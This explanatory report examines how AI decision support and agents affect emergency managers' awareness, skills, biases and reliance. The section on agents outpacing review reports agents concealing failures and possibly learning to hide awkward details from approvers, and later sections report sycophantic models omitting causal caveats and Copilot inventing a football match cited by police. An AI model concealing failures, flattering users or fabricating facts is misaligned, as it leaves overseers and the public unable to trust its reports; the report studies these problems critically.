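Perception suffers because the manager sees fewer raw observations. One of the 60 reports mentions the wet patch at the foot of the levee, but the summary has only the accurate statement "levee patrolled, no breach". Watching a display for long periods makes this worse. Vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes, according to the U.S. Air Force report. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews an analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which failure to monitor was the most common awareness error, usually because another task had distracted the pilots. In 1972 an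 airliner descended into the Everglades near Miami while its crew was busy with a faulty landing-gear light.

Comprehension suffers because a machine's summary replaces the manager's own interpretation. Someone who reads the raw reports has to work out how they fit together. People remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. A manager who read "evacuation will take longer than planned" may remember the conclusion but not that a fallen tree was the reason, and would then have no reason to revise the estimate when a crew clears the tree.

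To predict what will happen next, a person needs to understand how events are developing, and that usually depends on details a summary omits. Suppose residents of one street reported flooded cellars at 8.10, 8.25 and 8.40, each about 100 metres further from the river than the last. The water is advancing 100 metres every 15 minutes, so it should reach a care home 300 metres beyond the last cellar at 9.25. "Three flooded cellars in the mill district" is an accurate summary of those calls, but it leaves out the times and distances needed to calculate when the water will reach the care home.

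### Loss of skill

A person who still knows how to do the job can regain awareness of the situation in minutes. Skill fades over months or years and takes far longer to rebuild. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator may become inexperienced after a long time spent monitoring.

Emergency managers rarely face major floods, so they rely on minor ones for practice. If a river rises high enough to need a forecast eight times a year, an officer who works by hand makes 24 forecasts in three years. An officer who joins after the software is installed may make none. The second officer never acquires the skill that the first can lose without practice. On ordinary nights both do equally well because the software makes the forecasts.

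There is less evidence for skill loss than for lost awareness, because an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot detect decay over months. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of American experts, cites research in which periods of manual work within an automated task improved skill retention. This indirectly supports the idea that uninterrupted automation erodes skill, but it does not show how quickly an emergency manager would lose the ability to run an evacuation.

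### How researchers measure awareness

Asking people how well informed they feel is the easiest way to measure awareness, but it can mislead because people don't know what they have missed. A manager who never heard about the wet patch may feel more confident than a colleague who read the patrol's report and is unsure what to make of it. A fluent summary could widen this difference in confidence because it gives the reader no sign that anything is unresolved.

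Endsley's situation awareness global assessment technique, or SAGAT, compares what people believe with what is true. Researchers stop a simulation at random moments, blank the displays and ask questions about each level of awareness. In a flood exercise they might ask which roads are blocked, whether the remaining route can carry everyone in time, and where the water will be in half an hour. They score the answers against the simulator's record. Random timing keeps participants from memorising the display just before a stop.

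SAGAT has weaknesses too. It partly tests memory, so an officer who knows where to look up the number of free shelter beds may fail a question about it. It also needs a simulation in which the researchers know the true situation, so it can't be used during a real flood. Some studies instead infer awareness from performance, which brings back the circularity that critics of the concept object to. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which measured awareness predicted performance, but that count alone doesn't show how many studies looked for a link and found none.

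### What the experiments found

Endsley and Esin Kiris ran the best-known early test in 1995. Participants made route decisions in a car navigation task using an expert system, software that applies rules to give advice. The researchers varied how much control participants kept, from deciding alone, through accepting or rejecting advice, to full automation. Then the expert system failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

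People who had worked with automation were slower to decide after it failed, and slowest after full automation. They could still report the basic facts about as well as people who had worked without help, but they had a poorer understanding of what those facts meant. Participants had no second task to distract them, so Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working things out to passively following the machine.

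Two years later, Kaber and Endsley compared ten divisions of labour between person and machine. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, and could not catch them all. In two of the four ten-minute trials, control returned to the students three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers stopped the task at three random points to use SAGAT. Students eliminated the most boxes when they made the plan and the machine carried it out, and fewer when they and the machine drew up options together.

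*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which compares ways of dividing a task between people and machines, reports that people recovered worse from a failure if they had stopped carrying out the task themselves. Yet they had higher awareness when the machine selected the option. Higher awareness therefore does not always come with better recovery, and letting a machine choose does not always leave people less informed.

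In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see whether the mixed results followed a pattern. The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one, first by degree of automation and then by outcome, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The statistic they used, Kendall's tau, is easiest to see without ties:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

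Suppose a town tests three flood systems, A, B and C, where A is the least automated and C the most. People recover best when A fails, next best when C fails and worst when B fails. More automation goes with better recovery in only one of the three pairs, B and C, so τ = (1 − 2) / 3 ≈ −0.33. A τ of 1 would mean that more automation always went with a better result, and −1 that it always went with a worse one.

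| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation went with better routine performance and a lower workload, but also with poorer recovery from failures and lower awareness. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. The results varied a lot between experiments. Awareness fell in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, did not change in four and rose in two.

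The trade-off was sharpest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and colleagues infer that people who still choose for themselves stay aware enough to take over. If so, a recommendation to evacuate would put awareness at greater risk than a forecast of the water level, even if both are correct.

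The −0.90 for recovery deserves less confidence than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured recovery, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. The researchers also counted omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness, so part of the −0.29 for awareness may reflect people accepting bad advice, which can happen for reasons other than lost awareness.

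Even a well-supported trade-off doesn't make automation a mistake. If a system brings a benefit B each time it works, and costs C when it fails, which happens with probability p, it pays on average as long as

(1 − p) × B > p × C

If a system fails once in 100 uses, the harm from a failure can be up to 99 times the benefit of a normal use before the system does more harm than good. A system that saves a duty officer ten minutes on each quiet night would stay well below that limit if its failures also fell on quiet nights. A failure during an evacuation could do far more harm than ten minutes saved on each of 99 nights would make up for.

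### Whether trained professionals are affected

Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* disputes that the meta-analysis applies to complex work. Only four of its 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and those four show little sign of the trade-off. Pilots did better with more automation while it worked, but military personnel who planned routes for drones did worse. Only one of the four experiments measured recovery. It tested air traffic controllers and found that automation had no effect on recovery or on anything else it measured.

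Jamieson and Skraaning also report a then-unpublished study of their own, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full simulator. As researchers automated more of the operators' procedures, the operators' awareness rose, while their routine performance and workload did not change. This is good evidence that automation need not reduce awareness. But the reported results include no measure of how well the operators took over when the automation broke down, so they don't settle the argument about failures.

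Their broader objection is that ranking systems by "level" of automation is too crude to guide design. Airlines that tried to base policies on a fixed sequence of levels gave up, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in ways that don't fit one. The National Academies side with Endsley and other researchers who defend the levels on the grounds that using them forces designers to specify how people and machines divide the work. A town that accepts the objection can still ask whether its manager could continue without the software.

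Emergency managers resemble the nuclear operators in that they know their town and their job far better than a student knows a screen of moving boxes. But nuclear operators regularly rehearse failures in simulators, while a municipal official may have used the flood software in only two real emergencies. The results from students may therefore be the better guide to how emergency managers would take over from that software.

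### When filtering improves awareness

A manager without software would not be fully aware of the situation either. Reading 60 situation reports at three minutes each takes three hours. In 15 minutes the manager can read five, and if those are chosen at random, the chance of reading the one about the wet patch is 5 in 60, or about 8%. A summary that mentioned the wet patch even half the time would greatly improve the manager's perception.

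The research supports this reply. The National Academies conclude that AI which helps people understand events, particularly by integrating large and varied sets of data, is the most useful kind and the least likely to put them out of the loop. They see the greatest danger in systems that handle a whole function, from collecting data to acting on it. The U.S. Air Force report likewise says that people keep track more easily when software gathers and presents information than when it generates or selects options. Endsley's work underlies much of both reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviews would be. The nuclear operators are a more independent case. In Nepal, software that drafted plans for responders freed them to try more scenarios, though nobody measured their awareness.

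Automated monitoring frees people's attention, but this improves their awareness of a crisis only if they direct that attention to it. The National Academies note that organisations often automate a task so that people can do something else, which draws them away from overseeing it. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on how drivers use the freed attention as mixed, with some studies showing a marked increase in glances away from the road. A control-room manager who uses the saved hours to question the levee patrol will know more about the situation than before, but may know less if those hours go to answering calls from journalists.

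A summary also affects the three levels differently. It can make a manager aware of more facts but less able to explain them, which is close to what Endsley and Kiris found. Testing managers only on the facts would not reveal this loss of understanding.

### One picture, one error

A mistake on the common operational picture can mislead every agency at once. Suppose five agencies each check separately whether the riverside road is open, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they instead all rely on a shared map that is wrong 2% of the time, each agency is wrong less often, but all five are wrong together 2% of the time, which is 2,000 times as often. Real agencies talk to each other and make related mistakes, so the true difference would be smaller, but the shared map would still make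 all five more likely to be wrong together. This matters because a single agency with the right information can alert the others.

The agencies may also stop collecting their own observations. Before the map existed, the bus coordinator phoned a driver to ask about the road. Now that the map is on the wall, the call seems unnecessary, so the system never receives the driver's report, which could have corrected the map.

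Correcting the map doesn't undo what people have done because of it. Suppose a clerk marks the flooded riverside road as open at 9.15 and a patrol corrects the entry at 9.35. In those 20 minutes, the police may have reserved the other road for ambulances, the bus company may have sent its drivers to the river, and a shelter may have told its volunteers when to expect the first arrivals. After the correction, each agency has to work out which of its decisions depended on the old entry.

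Someone might also alter the data deliberately, and the National Academies warn that subtle attacks of this kind can seriously damage people's awareness and decisions. They recommend displays tailored to each role that still let people see what their colleagues know. Experiments on individuals can't show how quickly a mistake spreads through such a system or how often another agency catches it. In the Dutch exercises, services drew different conclusions from the same asbestos, which suggests that people do not simply absorb whatever the picture contains, although the facts on the screen were correct in those exercises.

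### Agents that outpace review

AI agents carry out many steps of a task without a person directing each one, and their speed creates another problem. In a flood, they might contact bus drivers, assign shelter beds and update the map at the same time, while an officer checks their work.

Suppose the agents together take four actions a minute, and the officer needs 30 seconds to review each one. The officer then gets through two a minute, and the backlog grows by two. After t minutes, the action under review is this many minutes old, where r is the number reviewed per minute and a is the number taken:

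delay = t × (1 − r / a)

If AI agents running an evacuation take four actions a minute and an officer spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, 90 actions are unreviewed after 45 minutes, and the officer is reviewing one taken 22.5 minutes earlier. Requiring agents to wait for approval would slow the evacuation to the officer's pace, but without that requirement, buses leave before the officer reviews the decision to send them. The officer can keep up by spending 15 seconds on each action, but that halves the scrutiny each one gets.

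Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make this outcome likely. Their August 2026 position paper draws on existing research and reports no new experiment. They describe a person who has to pursue a goal, grant permissions, check results and foresee harm, all while following a stream of plans, tool calls and messages between agents. People who face one request after another develop approval fatigue and stop reading closely what they approve.

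People then rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. An officer might similarly check that an agent's evacuation plan looks sound, but not whether the buses followed it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite findings that agents sometimes conceal failures, for instance by substituting another source for one they could not reach. Someone who reads only the agent's account of its work would have trouble discovering this.

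Mitchell and colleagues sum up the longer-term danger as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve work instead of doing it lose the knowledge they need to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they have not shown it happening. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train agents on them, the agents could learn from hurried approvals to produce plans that are easy to approve, with confident summaries and awkward details left out.

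One objection Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and a person has to follow its plan while it runs. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Much of their evidence on this point consists of developers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, and neither measured how well anyone supervised an agent over time.

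Better explanations and activity logs do little for an officer who is already 90 actions behind, because they take time to read. They can also be wrong. Logs would still be valuable after a failure, when someone has to reconstruct which buses went where.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that laws and safety rules demand oversight now, and that the claim that better-aligned agents will need less supervision relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Even an agent that made no mistakes could lose its connection partway through its work, and the officer would then have to find out which actions it had finished.

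## How skewed data and agreeable answers reach the decision

A decision support system can stay connected and calculate everything correctly but still mislead an emergency manager, because its data may leave out part of the town or its answer may depend on how the manager phrased the question. People decide what to record, which method to use and what to ask, so their biases can shape the result before the software calculates anything, and again when somebody reads the answer. Such systems may therefore not correct human bias as many people hope, even though software does not get tired or feel bound by earlier promises.

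### How biased crisis experts are

Experienced responders might catch such errors themselves. In *The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making*, Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2022) looked for four biases in online experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic. They compared 21 crisis experts, who averaged almost 11 years' experience, with 50 government and non-profit workers and 460 members of the public.

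The experts showed anchoring, the tendency to make estimates closer to a number one has just seen. Some participants saw the smallest sum the United Nations had allocated to a country for the pandemic, $60,000, and others saw the largest, $58 million. Everyone then estimated the average allocation. The experts' estimates averaged $11.4 million after the low figure and $18.0 million after the high one. In a flood, the first casualty figure on the radio could have the same effect, even if it is a guess.

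They also had a bias blind spot, the tendency to see other people as more biased than oneself. Participants rated themselves and others on eight biases, including one about automation, and the experts rated other people as more prone to that one than themselves. A manager who thinks automation bias is a problem for colleagues has little reason to double-check the flood display.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that supports what a person already thinks. Participants decided whether to join a field test of an AI tool for assessing crises, then chose which of ten articles about such tools they wanted to read. Members of the public chose more articles that supported their decision (1.75 on average) than articles that opposed it (1.38). The experts chose more opposing articles (1.67) than supporting ones (1.38), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

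Framing is the effect of describing the same outcomes in different words. Participants chose between a response with a certain result and one with an uncertain result. The researchers described the results in terms of either lives saved or lives lost.

| Group | Chose the certain result when it was lives saved | Chose it when it was lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 174 of 207 (84%) | 129 of 203 (64%) |
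| Government and non-profit workers | 18 of 23 (78%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| Crisis experts | 9 of 12 (75%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |

Paulus and colleagues conclude that the experts were the least biased group, including on framing. The table doesn't support the framing claim, because the wording shifted the experts' choices by 53 percentage points and the public's by about 20. The statistical model behind the claim estimated the effects of group and wording separately, so it can show that experts chose the certain result less often overall, but not that the wording swayed them less. The table doesn't establish that experts were more easily swayed either, because it includes only 21 of them. The groups did not differ significantly in anchoring or confirmation bias, so the best evidence for the experts' advantage is their smaller blind spot compared with the public's.

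The researchers suggest that crisis software could warn about one-sided wording, show evidence against the user's view and widen the range of estimates the user considers, but they did not test any of these functions. Software can show opposing evidence only if somebody has collected it.

### Who is counted

During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, officially reported cases in Sierra Leone came largely from areas with mobile phone coverage. *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* (Paulus, Fathi and colleagues, 2022) takes this as a sign that areas without coverage could not report their cases. Cases and coverage would overlap somewhat even with perfect reporting, because phone companies build masts where people live. But an area with no reported cases could have had no illness or no way to report it.

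Burkina Faso's 2021 national household survey shows how much a gap of this kind can hide. Armed conflict kept interviewers out of much of the country, and they fully covered only five of its 13 regions. In the Sahel region, where the violence was worst, the survey left out 28 of 41 sampling areas. The survey's results suggested that fewer young children were dying than a decade earlier.

Dianou, Masquelier and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11,387 women by phone for *Under-Five Mortality in Humanitarian Emergencies*. In the regions affected by conflict, deaths before the age of five rose from 47 per 1,000 live births in 2018–2019 to 82 in 2020–2022. A household survey showed no such rise, probably because it had skipped the most dangerous areas. An aid agency whose software relied on that survey would have underestimated the need in the places where it was growing.

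Phone surveys leave people out too. About 90% of women in the region around the capital own a mobile phone, but only 38% in the Sahel do. Even that figure comes from the household survey that missed most of the Sahel. Dianou and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this. If rural women's share of the sample is half their share of the census, for example, each rural woman's answers count double. This works if rural women with phones resemble rural women without them. If those without phones are poorer and lose more children, the true figure is higher than 82, but nobody has a complete record to check it against.

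The same arithmetic applies to emergency calls. Imagine two districts of the river town with 100 flooded homes each. In one, 90% of households can get a call through, and in the other 40% can, because many residents are elderly or their phones have run out of power. The display shows 90 flooded homes in the first and 40 in the second, so the first gets more than twice as many boats. A manager who knows the reporting rates can correct the counts:

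flooded homes ≈ reports / share of households able to report

This gives 100 for both districts. But if the water takes down the second district's phone mast, both the reports and the share fall to zero, and no correction can recover the number. The district then looks the same on the map as one that stayed dry.

### How a known error survives

People who notice that their data are skewed may still pass them on. Paulus, Fathi and colleagues observed this in an experiment in The Hague in January 2020. Of the 24 participants, 11 were experienced crisis analysts and ten were experienced decision-makers from organisations such as the Red Cross. The researchers also included three students because real teams often have to take in newcomers. Participants formed three groups, each responsible for one fictional country in an epidemic, and had to decide where to place treatment centres.

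The researchers adapted real Ebola data and hid a problem in them. In each country, they split the case numbers for the worst-hit district among the analysts' files. In one country, that district was Niprusxem:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in Niprusxem | 5 | 20 | 125 | 160 | 310 |

Each analyst's file held only one of the four months of data for Niprusxem, but all four months for the other 13 districts. In the combined files, Niprusxem had the most cases in the country. In any single file, it ranked no higher than fifth, and in the file with its first month, it ranked last. The researchers also gave only one analyst in each group the number of beds at each health facility.

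In the first stage, the analysts had two and a half hours to prepare maps, tables and charts. All three groups discovered that their case numbers differed, and one group warned the others, but none discovered the problem with the beds. Some analysts proposed merging the files, but no group finished merging them. In one typical case, an analyst put a single incomplete file in a shared folder and everyone else worked from it. With about 20 minutes left, another analyst called the data quality questionable but said they had to be quick. Every group presented numbers from one member's file.

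The decision-makers joined for the second stage and had an hour to place the centres. They received building blocks that each stood for ten beds, too few to cover every district. They began well by asking why parts of the map were empty and whether the data were trustworthy. One analyst answered that members of the group had received different datasets. Nobody proposed combining them. The people who held the missing numbers did not speak up, and the decision-makers did not insist. One decision-maker remarked that "indecision kills". All three groups then placed their centres using the skewed numbers.

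In the third stage, participants read one-line summaries of ten new datasets and chose which ones they wanted in full. Five datasets supported their choice of priority district, for example by showing that many health workers there were infected, and five opposed it, for example by showing that few were. The 17 people in the analysis chose an average of 2.94 supporting datasets and 1.82 opposing ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Although they knew their earlier data had been incomplete, they still mostly asked for information that agreed with their decision.

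Paulus and colleagues blame time pressure and a wish for harmony in the group. Both are plausible, but every group had a deadline, so the experiment can't show how much the deadline mattered. Combining a few spreadsheets is routine for professional analysts, so two and a half hours was probably enough. It may have mattered more that everyone was responsible for producing a map but no one was responsible for merging the files.

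Participants in this experiment showed confirmation bias, but the experts in the online study did not. Those experts made a quick choice alone about a trial of an AI tool, whereas the participants in The Hague spent an hour or more defending a plan with colleagues. People may hold on more tightly to a decision they have worked for. The difference could also be due to chance, since one study had 21 people and the other had 17.

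Software could have merged the files in seconds if someone had given it all of them. If it had searched only the shared folder, its summary would have left out the versions stored elsewhere.

### Two rankings from the same data

Even with the same complete data, the choice of method can change who appears to need help. Aid agencies often rank places by social vulnerability, meaning how badly a disaster would hurt the people there and how well they could cope. Some methods group the indicators according to theory and average them. Others combine indicators that rise and fall together, usually through principal component analysis.

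A simplified example from the river town shows why this matters. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more vulnerable:

| District | No car | Low income | Over 80 | Average of all three | Average after merging car and income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| South | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

A plain average ranks North first. An analyst may object that the households without a car are mostly the same ones that have a low income, so the average counts poverty twice. Merging the two columns ranks South first. Both methods are defensible, and the choice between them determines which district gets the first buses.

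Savelberg, Casali and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing hierarchical and inductive methods reveals fundamental differences in social vulnerability rankings*, applied two widely used social vulnerability indices, INFORM and SoVI, to the same 22 indicators for Burkina Faso's 351 communes in 2020. INFORM, developed by the European Commission's research centre, averages indicators within categories and then averages the categories. SoVI reduced the indicators to 15 statistical components. SoVI's ten most vulnerable communes were mainly in three regions and had many displaced people, while INFORM's ten were spread across the country. Some of INFORM's 20 most vulnerable communes ranked below 225th on SoVI.

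Savelberg and colleagues report that 75% of communes moved by more than 100 places between the two rankings. That is a surprisingly large share. For two completely random rankings, the expected share is

(1 − 100/351)² ≈ 0.51

so the two indices seem to agree less than chance would produce. One possible reason is that SoVI's analysts decide whether each component raises or lowers vulnerability by looking at its strongest indicators, and a component can contain weaker ones that point the other way. An error in the calculation or the reporting is also possible. The exact figure therefore needs checking, but the two top-ten lists already show that the choice of index could redirect aid.

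Neither index can be checked against a known answer, because vulnerability has no agreed measure. SAPEA contrasts this with weather forecasts, which can be compared with the weather that followed. (Tina Comes, who chaired SAPEA's working group, also co-wrote the Burkina Faso comparison and the epidemic experiment, so these three sources are not independent.) Both indices also let strength in one area offset weakness in another. Savelberg and colleagues question whether access to television helps a commune cope with an influx of displaced people.

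An agency could run both methods and start with the communes that rank high on both. That would protect it against the quirks of either method, but not against gaps in the data both methods use.

### Questions that invite agreement

Language models add another way for a person's expectations to shape the evidence. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer its user seems to want. It probably comes in part from training, in which developers ask people to compare answers and train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

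This can happen even when the user states no opinion, because a request can imply one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, June 2026) tested four language models on business data that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. In one scenario, companies that used AI agents held fewer meetings. The agents might have reduced the meetings, or companies already trying to cut meetings might have been more likely to adopt agents. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem of this kind.

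Between 92% and 100% of each model's answers were cautious when the user asked for an academic examination of the data, but only 7% to 18% were when the user asked for advice to present at a management meeting. Almost all of the cautious answers to the management-meeting requests came from one of the six scenarios, in which the user asked, "How should we judge this?" and 34 of 40 answers were cautious. In the other five, the user wanted a recommendation or help in arguing for one, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious.

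The models could detect the problem when prompted. After a single follow-up request to reconsider the judgement in terms of cause and effect, between 73% and 100% of each model's answers were cautious.

The gap between academic and practical requests is less dramatic than it looks, because the academic request also included an instruction to consider causal relationships and so asked for the caution that Okumura was measuring. The scenario with the open question is more informative because the models were cautious without that instruction, although it also covered a different subject from the other scenarios. One of the four models scored all the answers. Okumura independently scored 50 of them and agreed with the model's scores on 90%.

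An emergency manager might tell an AI assistant that three towns with automatic flood sirens had fewer deaths, and ask it to argue for buying sirens. The assistant could write a persuasive argument without mentioning that those towns also have higher levees. It would be less likely to leave out the levees if the manager asked whether the lower death counts are a good reason to buy sirens.

Agreement from a sycophantic assistant is weak evidence. In an example with invented figures, a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that waiting another hour is safe. Asked neutrally, the assistant answers "safe" in 90% of cases where waiting is safe and 20% of cases where it isn't. Asked "We can wait another hour, can't we?", it answers "safe" in 98% and 70% of those cases, respectively. An answer of "safe" should therefore raise the manager's estimate to about 82% after the neutral question, but only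 to about 58% after the leading one.

| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that waiting is safe if the assistant says it is | 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20) = 82% | 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.70) = 58% |
| Chance that waiting is unsafe if the assistant says it is | 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10) = 89% | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02) = 94% |

After the leading question, reassurance gives the manager very little information, while a warning is slightly stronger evidence than it would be after a neutral question. The danger is that the manager gives the answer "safe" the same weight however the question was worded.

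In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias had reached the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate graphic made with a chatbot. It showed where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, told the news site Grist that the manager had wanted local stakeholders to focus on the risk to the county. "It did what he wanted it to do," Myers said, "but it was not meteorologically accurate."

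That fits the definition of sycophancy, but the evidence is weak. Myers had heard about the graphic from a meteorologist, Grist does not name the county, and nobody has published the manager's request. The chatbot may have exaggerated the danger because the manager wanted a striking picture, or it may have been bad at forecasting wind. Either way, the manager started with a message and asked for a picture to support it.

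Chatbots can help word that message. Grist also describes how software from a company called EM1 rewrote a county's confusing flood alert to make clear who was warning whom and what to do. Where the original gave no location, the software left a blank for an official to fill in. Grist reports that most emergency agencies do not allow staff to use generative AI, but experts are certain that many employees use it anyway, often through personal accounts. An agency trying to find out why an answer was wrong may then have no record of the question.

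### A football match that never happened

In an official risk assessment, a British police force cited a football match that an AI assistant had invented. The Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025, and West Midlands Police advised the city's safety advisory group on the risks. On 16 October the group recommended that visiting fans receive no tickets. After public criticism, the police prepared a written report for another meeting on 24 October. They wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United in November 2023, but that match never took place.

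*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary, gives the inspectorate's preliminary findings. One person told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable of West Midlands Police had denied that the force used AI for the report, but later confirmed Copilot's role in a letter to Parliament, quoted in Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

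The invented match is unlikely to have caused the ban, because it first appeared in writing eight days after the group's decision and was not in the police briefing on the day of that decision. But the group's chair had intended to use the written report to reconsider the question from scratch. AI may also have contributed more than this one mistake. The parliamentary report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) states that some key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The evidence for this is confidential, and the committee's report does not date the query, so its effect on the original decision is unclear.

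Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the police assessment, and the Home Affairs Committee agreed. Of the eight inaccuracies Cooke listed in the written report, one was the invented match, and the other seven all made the visiting fans or the disorder in Amsterdam look more dangerous. For example, the report claimed that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police said that one Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal. It also claimed that 5,000 officers had been deployed, but the Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200. This pattern supports Cooke's conclusion, because careless mistakes alone would probably have included some that made the fans look less dangerous.

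The match was high-risk, as Cooke accepted. But the committee found that the police emphasised the danger from visiting fans and played down threats against them, including intelligence that some people in Birmingham planned to arm themselves. The force also didn't consult local Jewish representatives, who might have challenged its view, until after it had made its recommendation.

Investigators cannot trace all the errors to their source, because nobody recorded the police's online meeting with their Dutch counterparts and the officer who attended disposed of the handwritten notes after turning them into an email. A mistake could have arisen in the conversation, the notes or the email. Part of the report also bypassed the force's intelligence staff, whose job includes checking such claims. Checking West Ham's past fixtures would have exposed the invented match within minutes, but people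 have no reason to check a detail that fits the story they expect.

### Whether people follow advice that fits a stereotype

If people accept a false detail because it fits their expectations, they might also follow software more readily when its advice fits a prejudice, which researchers call selective adherence. Automation bias would make a manager tend to follow wrong advice about any district, while selective adherence would make them follow it more often when it concerns a group they already view negatively. For example, software might advise sending fewer buses to an immigrant neighbourhood because its residents are unlikely to leave. A manager who shares that assumption might approve the advice at once, but question the same advice about a wealthy suburb.

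The main evidence for selective adherence comes from the public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general automation bias in their experiments, but that participants were significantly more likely to follow an algorithm's negative advice when it concerned people from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

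In an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 260 people selected job applicants with the help of an algorithm's scores. Only some participants saw scores that were biased against certain applicants, and about 60% of them did not report noticing the bias when asked. Those with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were more likely to miss it, which fits selective adherence.

Yet people who received biased scores also changed more of them than people who received unbiased scores, which suggests that they do not simply accept a machine's prejudice. The two results are compatible because a person can raise one applicant's unfairly low score, and then another's, without noticing the pattern. The final selection may still have been unfair, since people may have corrected only the most obvious cases.

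The evidence so far suggests that selective adherence happens in some settings but is not a general rule. Neither team studied a crisis, in which a manager would have less time to correct individual scores and might never meet the people concerned. An agency could test for selective adherence in an exercise by giving staff identical recommendations about different neighbourhoods and comparing how often they overrule the recommendations for each.

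## Whether people advised by AI decide better than either alone

An emergency manager who sometimes follows wrong advice may still decide better with software than without it, because good advice also corrects some of the manager's own mistakes. The balance depends on how often the AI is right (p), how often the person ends up right when the AI is right (r), and how often the person ends up right when the AI is wrong (w):

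accuracy of the pair = p × r + (1 − p) × w

Suppose a manager working alone makes the right decision 80% of the time. With advice, the manager decides correctly 95% of the time when the AI is right (r = 0.95) and 40% of the time when it is wrong (w = 0.40). If the AI is right 90% of the time, the advised manager decides correctly 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 89.5% of the time.

| AI alone | Manager alone | Pair |
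|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 89.5% |
| 85% | 80% | 86.8% |
| 60% | 80% | 73% |

When the AI is right 90% of the time, a manager advised by it decides much better than the manager alone and slightly worse than the AI alone. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, as might happen in an unfamiliar crisis, the manager would do better without it.

Right advice raises this manager's accuracy by 15 points, from 80% to 95%, and wrong advice lowers it by 40 points, from 80% to 40%. The advice therefore improves the manager's accuracy overall only if the AI is right more than about 2.7 times as often as it is wrong, which means p, the AI's own accuracy, must exceed about 0.73. The manager and the AI together are also more accurate than the AI alone only if p is below about 0.89. Above that, the manager decides wrongly despite right advice more often than they correct wrong advice.

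In practice, r and w would change. A manager who checks less as the software improves will have a lower w, and the cases that mislead the software may be hard for people too.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't show whether they follow its advice when they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured what people did with AI advice. Ten used the traditional approach, which looks only at the final decision. Under this approach, following wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting right advice counts as under-reliance.

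This approach can't distinguish a person whom the AI misled from one who had already made the same mistake. Another ten experiments used a pair of measures, introduced in 2023, that require people to answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI's advice is right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI's advice is wrong.

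The manager in the example might produce these results over 1,000 decisions with an AI that is right 90% of the time:

| | First answer right | First answer wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (900) | 720 | 180 | 855 |
| AI wrong (100) | 80 | 20 | 40 |

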